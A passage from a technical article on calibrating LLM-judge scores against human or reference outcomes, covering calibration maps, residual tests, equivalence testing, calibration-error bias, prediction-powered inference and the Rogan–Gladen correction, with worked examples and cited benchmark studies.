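| Two-stage map with answer length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

The isotonic map cut the error by almost three-quarters but hardly changed the ranking, as expected when the same rescaling applies to every policy. Adding length improved the ranking but made the level estimates slightly less accurate, so the better map depends on whether the team needs to rank policies or estimate their levels. Because the labels came from GPT-5, the two-stage map learned how that model's ratings vary with length, and people's ratings may vary differently.

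A judge can also produce several inputs for the map. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask a model to grade each item on several points of a fixed rubric in a single call, then train a small model on human labels to combine the grades. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, this method reached a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, up from 0.60 when calibrating a single score. With the same method, an open model with nine billion parameters reached 0.70, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1 without calibration.

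A strictly increasing map of one score can't change the order of the cases, so a gain in rank correlation has to come from the extra information in the rubric. But each added input also makes the fit more likely to pick up noise.

### Cross-fitting and the labelled range

The table, the line, the logistic curve and the isotonic map all have an average residual of zero on the data used to fit them, so that zero is not evidence of calibration. Squared residuals on the same data understate the error on new cases. When a score has only five labels, the expected mean squared residual around their average is a third smaller for those five than for new cases, because the average was computed from them.

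Cross-fitting gives fairer residuals without permanently setting labels aside. The company divides its 500 labelled conversations into five folds of 100, fits the map on four folds and predicts the outcomes in the fifth. It repeats this until every conversation has a prediction from a map fitted without its outcome. It then refits the map on all 500 for everyday use. Conversations from the same customer should go in the same fold. Otherwise, the map could be fitted on one of a customer's conversations and tested on another, which could make the residuals too small.

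Cross-fitting can't show how the map performs at scores that have no labels. Suppose a continuous judge gave the labelled answers scores between 1.5 and 4.2, and a new prompt produces answers with scores of 4.8. Isotonic regression requires the prediction at 4.8 to be at least as high as at 4.2, but there are no outcomes to determine how much higher. The usual software repeats the prediction at 4.2, so the map is flat beyond the labelled scores, as tree-based maps also are. A linear map continues its slope and a logistic one keeps approaching 0 or 1, which may look more natural but is no better supported by the data.

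Landesberg and Narayan warn of a problem when more than 5% of scores fall outside the labelled range, particularly if the map is flat at the edge. They then advise against making claims about the outcome's level until someone has labelled cases outside that range.

### Spotify's study of Upworthy headlines

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) tested several kinds of map against results from real experiments. They used Upworthy's archive of 32,487 tests from 2013 to 2015, in which the website showed visitors different headlines for the same article at random and recorded how many people clicked. They removed tests affected by a randomisation fault and headlines shown fewer than 100 times, then paired the two most-shown headlines in each remaining test, which gave 3,603 pairs. In 417 of these, exactly one headline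 was a question, so the researchers could measure the effect of asking a question.

For each headline, S is the average of ten GPT-4o-mini predictions of the share of typical Upworthy readers who would click on it, and Y is the actual click rate. The maps also used the headline's length, the calendar week and the number of headlines in the test. Cross-fitting kept both headlines from a test in the same fold.

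| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Distance from the human effect (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear map | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The raw predictions got the direction right and recovered 39% of the effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that the tree-based maps closed the gap, because the maps' estimates fell within sampling error of the human result. That reading is generous, because both estimates still miss about a third of the effect. For the random forest, the data are compatible with recovering anywhere from about a fifth of the effect to all of it.

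In a separate check, the researchers fitted the maps on the earliest 80% of the question tests and applied them to the remaining 84. Actual click rates in the later tests averaged 0.20 percentage points above the linear map's predictions, a difference of 3.8 standard errors. The random forest missed by 1.6 standard errors and the boosted trees by 1.4, both within sampling error. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for general readers, presents the 3.8 as a test of the effect of changing headlines. In the paper, it is the average residual, so it bears on claims about the level of click rates.

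Persson and colleagues attribute the linear map's failure to a curved relationship between predictions and clicks. The choice of inputs may also have contributed. The inputs included the calendar week, so the later tests lay at or beyond the end of the fitted range. Beyond that range, a linear map extends any trend over time, whereas trees hold their last value.

Memorisation could have made the model look better than it is. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, say that valid predictions require that a model's training data not overlap with the researcher's sample. The Spotify team checked for overlap by giving GPT-4o-mini the first four words of 300 headlines and asking it to finish them. The completions shared few words with the originals, which is decent evidence that the model hadn't memorised the headlines, but the check doesn't directly test whether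 it had seen the click rates.

Headlines are also close to the easiest case for a language model, as Spotify acknowledges in its summary, because the change being tested is a short piece of text. Calibration did help in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, which reports substantially smaller errors in the size of effects across 67 past marketing tests, though systematic problems remained.

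### Noise in the judge's scores

Persson and colleagues took ten predictions per headline because a single one is noisy. If a judge scores the same answer twice at a non-zero temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), it may give a 3 and then a 4. Write each score as S = θ + ε, where θ is the average the judge would give over endless repeats and ε is the random part. A linear map fitted to single scores has its slope multiplied by

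R = Var(θ)/(Var(θ) + Var(ε)),

where the variances are among cases with the same covariates. The slope flattens because some high scores are high only by luck, and the outcomes behind them are ordinary.

The flatter map is still right for predicting a single case from a single noisy score, but it understates the gain when the company compares policies. Suppose prompt A's average score is 0.4 points above prompt B's, and each point of θ adds 0.20 to the solved share, so the true gain is 0.08. Over thousands of conversations, the noise cancels out of the two average scores but still flattens the fitted slope. If noise and signal have equal variance, R is 0.5, the slope is 0.10 and the predicted gain is only 0.04.

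Averaging K independent scores for each case divides Var(ε) by K. In this example, averaging four scores raises R to 0.80 and the predicted gain to 0.064, and averaging ten raises them to 0.91 and 0.073. The company has to refit the map on the averages, because a map fitted to single scores still has the flattened slope.

In a simulation with deliberately heavy noise and a true effect of 0.30, Persson and colleagues estimated the effect as 0.02 from one draw and 0.28 from 200. On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few draws. The boosted-tree estimate was closer to the human effect with about five draws than with ten, so other errors in that estimate were probably larger than the remaining noise.

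Averaging removes only the random part of the error. A judge that always overrates long answers will do so in all ten scores. Setting the temperature to zero makes the score repeatable but doesn't correct this bias.

Noise can also make a good proxy look poor. Schultzberg treats each past product change as one case, with S as the measured change in the judge's score and Y as the measured change in the outcome. In his example, the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on the outcome. But only 80% of the observed variation in S and 50% of that in Y is real, so S explains only 24% of the variation in Y (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24). A team looking at its launch records might wrongly discard that judge. On 183 changes from the Upworthy archive, however, he found only a weak relationship even though S and Y were both measured precisely. His decision rule allows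 a team to skip an experiment when the judge's evidence is strong enough, but under that rule all 183 changes needed a live test.

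## Testing the map in a new setting

A map fitted under one prompt may be wrong for the next. To check, the support company draws a random sample of conversations under the new prompt, has the same judge score them, and labels them using the same definition of a solved problem. It does not refit the old map using the new labels.

### The mean residual

The coarsest check is to subtract the map's prediction from each new outcome and average these differences, called residuals. If the map predicts that the new prompt solves 60% of problems and the true mean residual is −0.05, the prompt solves 55%. Landesberg and Narayan use a one-sample t-test to check whether the mean residual is zero. The test divides the mean residual by its standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and n is the number of labels. If the true mean were zero, a ratio above about 2 or below about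 −2 would occur less than 5% of the time.

The map may fail the test because the new prompt changed the outcomes that go with each score, or because the map was slightly wrong from the start, since the company fitted it on few labels. A company that only wants to know whether it can use the old map doesn't need to know which explanation is right. To conclude that the new prompt changed the outcomes, it also has to allow for the map's own uncertainty. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that uncertainty by refitting the map several times, leaving out a different fold of the original labels each time.

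### How many labels the test needs

The smallest mean error that the test will detect 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n,

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. If outcomes are graded on a scale from 0 to 1, residuals might have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Yes-or-no outcomes vary more. In the support case the standard deviation is 0.39, even with a perfect map.

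| Labels | Detectable mean error, σ = 0.2 | Detectable mean error, σ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 780 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2,900 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Halving the detectable error takes four times as many labels. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy, which is enough to catch a gross failure but would often miss a five-point error in the share of problems solved.

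Testing several policies at once raises the chance of a false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With four policies, each test runs at 1.25%, and the smallest error detectable with 200 labels rises from 0.04 to about 0.047 when σ is 0.2. A team that repeats the test every week needs a different procedure, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

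### Regression, score bands and subgroups

The mean residual can't reveal errors that cancel. Under prompt C, discussed earlier, the map predicted 0.57 and 0.30 where the true averages were 0.47 and 0.40, and the mean residual was zero. A regression of the outcome on the prediction,

Y = a + b f(S),

exposes the problem. If the map is right, a is 0 and b is 1. Under C, the intercept is 0.32 and the slope is 0.26, so conversations whose predictions differ by ten points differ by less than three points in their average outcomes.

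A straight line can still miss errors in the middle of the range. Say the company labels 500 conversations under a fourth prompt, D, and gets these results.

| Judge's score | Labels | Predicted | Solved share | Mean residual | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 | +1.2 |
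| 5 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| All | 500 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.1 |

The mean residual is close to zero, and the regression gives an intercept of 0.00 and a slope of 1.00. But the map overstates the solved share at a score of 3 by 15 points. If the company phones customers whose predicted chance of a solved problem is below 0.40, it will wrongly leave out everyone with a score of 3, whose true average is 0.35.

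A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. Each point stands for one band of scores, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the average outcome on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal mark predictions that are too high. Landesberg and Narayan draw a 95% interval around each point and check whether the intervals cover the diagonal.

With five bands, at least one interval will miss the diagonal about 23% of the time even if the map is perfect. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by testing each band at the 1% level, so a band fails only if its residual is at least about 2.6 standard errors. Under D, only the score of 3 has a residual that large. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that the correction is often stricter than necessary when tests share data but barely so here, because every band contains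 different cases.

Errors can also cancel between groups within a score band. Under the original prompt, the map's value of 0.80 for a score of 4 was right overall but five points too low for English conversations and 15 points too high for Spanish ones. Averaging the residuals by language would reveal this if there were enough labels. A sample of 200 that happens to include 20 Spanish conversations can detect only errors of about 24 points or more among them. The company will also miss errors in any group it doesn't think to check.

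### Binned calibration error

Many teams prefer to summarise these results in one number, the binned calibration error, which machine-learning papers usually call expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they take the absolute value of each band's mean residual and average these values, weighting each band by its share of the cases. For prompt D, the binned calibration error is 0.058.

A perfect map wouldn't have a binned error of zero, though. When a band's true error is zero, its estimated error is sometimes a little above zero and sometimes a little below. Taking absolute values makes all of these positive, so they no longer cancel. If the estimate follows a normal distribution with standard error σ_b, the average absolute value is

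σ_b × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 σ_b.

Across the company's five bands, even a perfect map would have an average binned error of 0.029 with 500 labels and about 0.09 with 50, because of sampling noise. The 0.058 under D is twice the average for 500 labels, but it would be unremarkable with 50.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding bias. They demonstrate it, using a smooth curve in place of bands, on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The average calibration error was 13.0 per thousand with 500 patients in the test sample and 4.4 with 32,000, although neither the model nor the population had changed. A perfect model would have averaged 12.0 with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error in the small sample could have been noise.

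Binned error can make comparisons between groups misleading. If a map is equally accurate for English and Spanish speakers but the company has far fewer Spanish labels, the binned error will usually be higher for Spanish.

The most effective correction that Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested shrinks every estimated error by the same factor, chosen so that true errors of the reduced size plus sampling noise would produce the observed average. If the observed average is no higher than a perfect model's, the corrected value is zero. In the heart-attack example with 500 patients, the correction lowered the estimated error from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, still above the 3.9 it gave with 32,000 patients. For prompt D, it makes little difference, reducing the estimated error from 0.058 to about 0.049. In simulations, it sometimes overcorrected when a model was clearly miscalibrated.

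*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias of the usual estimate by splitting the labels. For absolute error, it uses one part of the data to decide whether predictions in each region are too high or too low, then measures the average error in that direction on the other part. With a perfect map, the chosen directions are arbitrary and the held-out errors average zero. Choosing the wrong direction can only lower the expected estimate, so the method understates miscalibration on average.

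### Choosing bands for a continuous score

When a judge has only five possible scores, each score can be its own band. With a continuous score, someone has to choose the bands, and wide bands can hide errors. If the company put scores 2 and 3 under prompt D into one band, the map would predict 0.39 and the solved share would be 0.35. That difference is well within sampling error, although the map is off by 10 points at one score and by 15 in the opposite direction at the other. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, apart from sampling noise, the error measured with bands never exceeds the true calibration error. It also gives an example in which the true error is 0.5 but the error measured with two bands is close to zero.

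In narrow bins, fewer errors cancel out, but each bin contains fewer cases, so the estimates are noisier. In the simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the number of bins that minimised the bias rose with the sample size. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives an upper limit on the number of bins for a related problem, testing forecasts of a full probability distribution. The limit grows with the square of the sample size. In his example, the forecast errors alternate between too high and too low over 50 cycles. With 5,000 cases, the formula allows up to 303 bins, enough to separate the highs from the lows. With 500 cases, it would allow only three, so nearly all the errors would cancel inside the bins.

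Other tests don't use bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by prediction, multiply each residual by the next one in the list, and average the products. If the map is perfect, neighbouring residuals are unrelated and the products average zero. If the map is too high or too low over a range of predictions, neighbouring residuals there tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. The expected value of this average never exceeds the mean squared calibration error.

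One version of their test has a guaranteed false-alarm rate at any sample size, but it fails a map only when the error is large. With 500 labels and predictions near 0.5, the average product has to exceed about 0.05, roughly the value expected if the map were off by 22 points everywhere.

No method can remove the difficulty entirely when predictions vary continuously, because the true average outcome could jump up and down between any two nearby predictions, and no finite sample would rule that out. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that every estimator of squared calibration error is badly wrong for some distribution of the data, however many labels there are. *T-Cal* (2022) proves a similar limit for tests, then makes testing possible by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with predictions. The proof that Chatterjee and Barber cite doesn't apply to a five-point score, since the company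 can collect as many labels as it likes at each point.

### Equivalence testing

A map can pass the mean residual test because the company labelled too few cases. Suppose the residuals from 50 labelled cases have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the true mean runs from about −0.11 to +0.01. It includes zero, so the map passes, but the map could still be overstating the policy's average outcome by ten points. The company has learned a bound on the error, and it should report the interval along with the verdict.

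Very large samples cause the opposite problem. No fitted map is exactly right, so with enough labels almost any map will fail the test, even if its error is too small to matter.

Equivalence testing addresses both problems by having the company state a tolerance in advance. The standard procedure, which Schuirmann published in 1987, assumes that the error is at least as large as the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. At the usual 5% level, the map passes if the 90% interval for the mean residual lies entirely within the tolerance. The three cases below use σ = 0.2 and a tolerance of ±0.05.

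| Labels | Mean residual | t-test for zero error | 90% interval | Shown to be within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.05 | Pass | −0.097 to −0.003 | No |
| 200 | −0.02 | Pass | −0.043 to +0.003 | Yes |
| 5,000 | −0.01 | Fail | −0.015 to −0.005 | Yes |

With 50 labels, a perfect map has only about a 10% chance of passing this equivalence test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 140 labels, or about 510 if the outcomes are yes-or-no, as in the support case. Tightening the tolerance to ±0.02 raises the 140 to about 860.

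The tolerance for error in the map should depend on the decision it will inform. If the map predicts that prompt A beats prompt B by eight points, the ranking is correct as long as each prompt's mean residual is less than four points from zero.

Valentin also recommends tolerances, which can be one-sided, so that a forecaster fails for being overconfident but never for being too cautious. A company might similarly accept a map that understates how many problems it solves. Valentin's rule fails a forecaster only when the data show that its error exceeds the tolerance. This avoids rejecting good forecasters over trivial errors, but with very few cases almost any forecaster will pass, so passing does not establish that a forecaster is accurate.

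### The Chatbot Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan also tried the mean residual test on their 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, which were opening questions in English. The five policies were:

- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with the instruction to be a helpful assistant;
- a clone with the same model and instruction but a different random seed;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- the base model with a prompt to imagine parallel universes and choose the answer that most improves the user's life;
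- an unhelpful policy with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap model, and the outcome was GPT-5's rating rather than a person's. Both models rated every answer from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, using identical instructions. Passing the test therefore shows that the cheap model's ratings of a policy's answers still convert into GPT-5's ratings on average. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the residuals won't show it.

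The researchers fitted the map on the base policy and tested the other four at the Bonferroni level of 1.25%. The clone, the larger model and the parallel-universes prompt passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the map overstated that policy's quality by 31 points out of 100 on average. All five policies answered the same questions, so the failure came from the answers and how the judge scored them.

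The clone is a useful control because if the map failed on the same model with the same prompt, we would have reason to doubt the test. The unhelpful policy shows that the test detects an extreme failure. The benchmark provides little evidence about cases between these extremes, since the other two policies are ordinary assistants from the same family of models. A prompt that made answers slightly more flattering or longer would be a harder and more realistic case.

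In a second experiment with a real outcome, the policies wrote solutions to 257 short programming problems from the MBPP collection. The judge (GPT-4o-mini) estimated the chance that each solution was correct, and unit tests determined whether it was. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on solutions by GPT-4o. The map passed for two other prompts given to the same model, but failed by −0.280 for a policy instructed to write buggy code. It also failed by −0.065 (p = 0.006) when GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and so judged its own work.

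The paper attributes this last failure to a model favouring its own output. This is plausible, but GPT-4o-mini was also weaker at programming, with 81% of its solutions passing the tests against 87% for GPT-4o. A judge may overlook a bug because it would have made the same mistake, or because it misses bugs in anyone's code. Testing a second judge of similar ability would help distinguish these explanations.

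An error of this size is also easy to miss. If the residuals vary as much as they do in the support case, a test with 50 labels would detect an error of 0.065 only about one time in five, and a test with 200 labels would detect it about two times in three.

### Reuse, recalibrate or refuse

Under Landesberg and Narayan's rule, the team reuses the map if a policy passes the test. If the policy fails, the team either recalibrates with labels from that policy or makes no claim about the policy's level. Adding a tolerance makes the rule stricter when there are few labels and more lenient when there are many.

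| 90% interval for the mean residual | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely within the tolerance | Reuse the map |
| Entirely outside it | Refit the map on labels from the new policy, or report only the average of the labelled outcomes |
| Partly inside and partly outside | Label more cases, and make no level claim until the interval is narrow enough |

After refitting the map, the company needs cross-fitting or another batch of labels to test it. A quicker correction is to keep the old map and add the mean residual to its average prediction. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to refuse the level claim by default, because the correction fixes only the average.

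A policy that fails the test may still have a clear place in the ranking. They say this was true of the unhelpful policy, which they give a corrected value of about 0.48, against about 0.75 for the others. These figures are not quite consistent. If 0.48 already includes the correction of −0.31, the uncorrected estimate was 0.79, which would have ranked the worst policy first. More likely, 0.48 is the estimate before correction, since their estimates ranked most pairs of policies correctly with the unhelpful one included.

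The main objection to the rule is that opposite errors cancel in the mean, as they did under prompts C and D. Landesberg and Narayan accept this, and describe the mean test as necessary but not sufficient for stronger kinds of calibration. When a decision needs more, they suggest testing residuals in ten score bands and in important subgroups. The mean test is enough to support a claim about the policy's average over the cases sampled, but not decisions about phoning individual customers or claims about a different mix of questions.

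The finer audit also needs more labels to detect an error of the same size. If 200 labels are spread over ten bands, each band gets 20. With σ = 0.2 and a Bonferroni correction, the detectable error in a band is about 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the overall mean. It is often better to concentrate the labels where a wrong prediction would change a decision. For the phone calls, that means the scores on either side of the cut-off, 2 and 3. With 100 labels at each, the company would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point error under prompt D.

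## Estimating average outcomes from proxy scores

A team that only wants to know an average outcome can estimate it by adding the mean residual to the map's average prediction, even if nobody has tested the map.

### The residual-corrected estimate

Suppose the company has judge scores for n conversations and has labelled a random m of them. Its estimate of the average outcome is

(1/n) Σ f(S) + (1/m) Σ (Y − f(S)),

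where the first sum covers all n conversations and the second covers the m labelled ones. If the company fixed f before drawing the labels, the expected value of the estimate is

E[f(S)] + E[Y − f(S)] = E[Y].

The f terms cancel, so the estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the map is. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same proof for opinion surveys, where a small sample of real answers corrects predicted answers for a much larger group.

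The quality of the map still affects the precision of the estimate. For a calibrated map, the variance is

Var(f(S))/n + Var(Y − f(S))/m,

and the second term usually dominates because labels are scarce. The table compares several maps on the support data, with 10,000 scores, 500 labels and a true average of 0.60.

| Map | Average prediction | Mean residual | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
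|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| f − 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Constant 0.60 (ignores the judge) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| 2f | 1.20 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Raw score, 1 to 5 | 3.32 | −2.72 | 0.60 | 0.047 |

With the original map, 500 labels give as precise an estimate as about 780 would without a judge. Shifting the map by ten points does not reduce precision. Doubling it removes the benefit of using the judge, and using the raw scores makes the estimate half as precise as averaging the labels alone.

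The company can't correct the map using residuals from the same labels it was fitted to, because those residuals usually average zero by construction. Landesberg and Narayan compute the average prediction from a map fitted on all the labels, and the residuals from cross-fitted predictions. If some conversations were more likely to be labeled than others, each residual also needs a weight, as in the earlier sampling example.

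### When the labels stop

The correction works only for the population and period that the labels came from. Say the map predicts 0.63 for October and the October labels have a mean residual of −0.04, so the company reports 0.59. In November the map predicts 0.65, but the company collects no labels. It could subtract 0.04 again and report 0.61, but that assumes the map's error hasn't changed, which the company can't check without November labels.

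Decisions about individual customers depend on f even when labels are plentiful, because the correction changes only the average. Under prompt D, for example, the correction would not change the error at a score of 3. An estimate for Spanish speakers needs the mean residual among Spanish conversations.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published the current form of this method in *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the idea to survey sampling, and the review *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) describes a 2020 forerunner called post-prediction inference.

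A refinement called PPI++ adds a tuning weight λ:

average labelled outcome + λ × (average prediction over all cases − average prediction over labelled cases).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. When there are many more scores than labels, the best λ is close to the slope of a regression of Y on the prediction. For the raw scores in the table, this λ is 0.23, which reduces the standard error from 0.047 to 0.018.

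Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with a random labelled slice and a large sample, the most precise estimate based only on the score uses the calibration map, f(S) = E[Y | S]. PPI uses the judge's raw output instead, while PPI++ rescales that output by a single factor. For a yes-or-no judge, this single factor is enough to match the most precise estimate. In a simulation with a three-point score and a curved relationship to the outcome, all the corrected methods gave valid intervals, but a flexible map gave the narrowest ones.

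Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Because λ is unstable when labels are scarce, the software shrinks it according to how uncertain it is. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and rejects judges below 0.2. With unlimited scores and a well-chosen λ, a squared correlation of ρ² makes each label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, so these cut-offs correspond to gains of 67% and 25% in the effective number of labels. The support judge's squared correlation is 0.37, just below the 0.4 cut-off.

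The method is still little known outside statistics. Arawjo found only ten results for its name in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library. Researchers more often show that a judge agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its raw scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive in Arawjo's simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

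### Intervals that include the uncertainty of the map

A company might skip the residual term and average f(S) over its 10,000 conversations. If it treats the map as exact, the standard error is √(0.090/10,000) = 0.003. But the map's five values are estimated from only 500 labels. If the labelled customers with a score of 4 happened to have better outcomes than is typical for that score, the map would be too high for all 3,200 conversations with that score. Allowing for sampling error in the map raises the standard error sixfold, to 0.018.

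A 95% interval that ignores the map's uncertainty would therefore contain the true average only about 26% of the time. Scoring 100,000 conversations with the same 500 labels would lower this to about 9%, because the interval would be much narrower but the estimate hardly more accurate.

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) gives the same warning for win rates, where Y records whether policy A's answer beats policy B's and S is the difference between their scores. Its estimator averages the fitted map without a residual term, so any bias in the map carries over into the estimated win rate.

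Landesberg and Narayan measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average in their Arena benchmark, leaving out the unhelpful policy.

| Method | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, map treated as fixed | 15–52% |
| Calibrated scores, jackknife | 70–89% |
| Residual-corrected estimate, bootstrap that refits the map | about 95% (93–99%) |

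The jackknife adds the variation between the leave-one-fold-out maps to the standard error. The bootstrap resamples the prompts with replacement, refits the map and recalculates the corrected estimate. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

The last row differs from the others in two ways, because it uses both the bootstrap and the residual correction. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement over the jackknife came from the bootstrap itself. The correction probably matters, because the uncorrected estimates were too high on average when few cases had labels. With 5% of cases labelled, the errors varied about nine times as much as the reported standard errors implied when the map was treated as fixed, and three times as much with the jackknife. With the corrected bootstrap, the errors varied as much as the standard errors implied.

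These results don't settle which interval to use in very small samples. The smallest setting had 250 prompts and about 12 labels, fewer than Arawjo's software accepts, yet the bootstrap interval contained the true value 93% of the time. Based on simulations with several types of data, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. A team with a dozen labels would do better to collect more labels than to rely on one benchmark.

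### The Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no judges

For a judge that only passes or fails answers, there is an older alternative, the misclassification correction mentioned earlier. Epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. Let p be the share of answers the judge passes, q₁ the share of right answers it passes (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of wrong answers it fails (its specificity). Then

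p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

where θ is the true share of right answers. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The judge in the earlier example passed 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it passes 66% of a system's answers, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.60.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a J below 1 magnifies any error in the numerator. The correction also uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although a random sample of labels could also estimate the average outcome directly. With 500 random labels and 10,000 verdicts from the example judge, the standard errors are as follows:

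| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Average of the labels alone | 0.022 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.029 |
| PPI with the judge's raw verdicts | 0.019 |
| Residual-corrected estimate with a calibrated map | 0.017 |

Even with a fairly good judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. Its advantage is that it is robust to a labelled slice with an unrepresentative mix of right and wrong answers.

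Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger gap. On 9,999 pairs of Arena answers, their method had a typical error of 0.004, against 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen with the best cut-off they found, and its intervals were nine times narrower. They were comparing a rival with their own method, which used the judge's continuous score, while Rogan–Gladen used only a yes or no. The 0.004 is also smaller than the random error of about 0.005 from labelling all 9,999 pairs, so it probably measures distance from this sample's average. In their experiment with distorted labelled slices, the gap was only about 3.5 to one when the slice was undistorted.

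Chen and colleagues also favour an estimator of this kind, partly because they prove that PPI's variance is never higher than Rogan–Gladen's when the labelled slice is random, the sample is large and the judge does better than guessing. They also tested the methods on human votes from three Arena match-ups involving Claude Opus 4, labelling a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and the calibrated estimate, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range. But a tenth of the votes is only about 45, and a plain average of 45 votes would have an interval about 0.25 wide. With judges this weak and so few labels, PPI++ and the calibrated estimate apparently gained nothing from the judge.

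*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* has a more cautious lay summary in its version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The summary describes the calibration approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

Rogan–Gladen works best when J is large and the event isn't rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J is 0.84. If the model called 5% of new pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. It would be 3.4% if the model had classified one more dissimilar pair correctly. The paper's intervals allow for this uncertainty by resampling the two error rates along with the scientific papers.

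At the other extreme, *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents where human reviewers confirmed 23. When p is 0, the formula can't give a positive defect rate, whatever the judge's sensitivity. A residual-corrected estimate would equal the average of the labels, provided they came from a random sample.

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another can bias the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this bias grows in proportion to 1/J. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In the paper's worst case, sharing error rates between the models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. PPI++ avoids this problem by using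 labels from each model, but it requires more labels.

### Dividing a budget between scores and labels

Write the variance of the corrected estimate as a/n + b/m, where a is the variance of the predictions and b is the variance of the residuals. A score costs c and a label costs C. An extra dollar spent on scores buys 1/c of them and reduces the variance by about a/(cn²), while a dollar spent on labels reduces it by b/(Cm²). At the best split these are equal, since otherwise moving money from one to the other would help. Therefore

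m/n = √(bc/(aC)).

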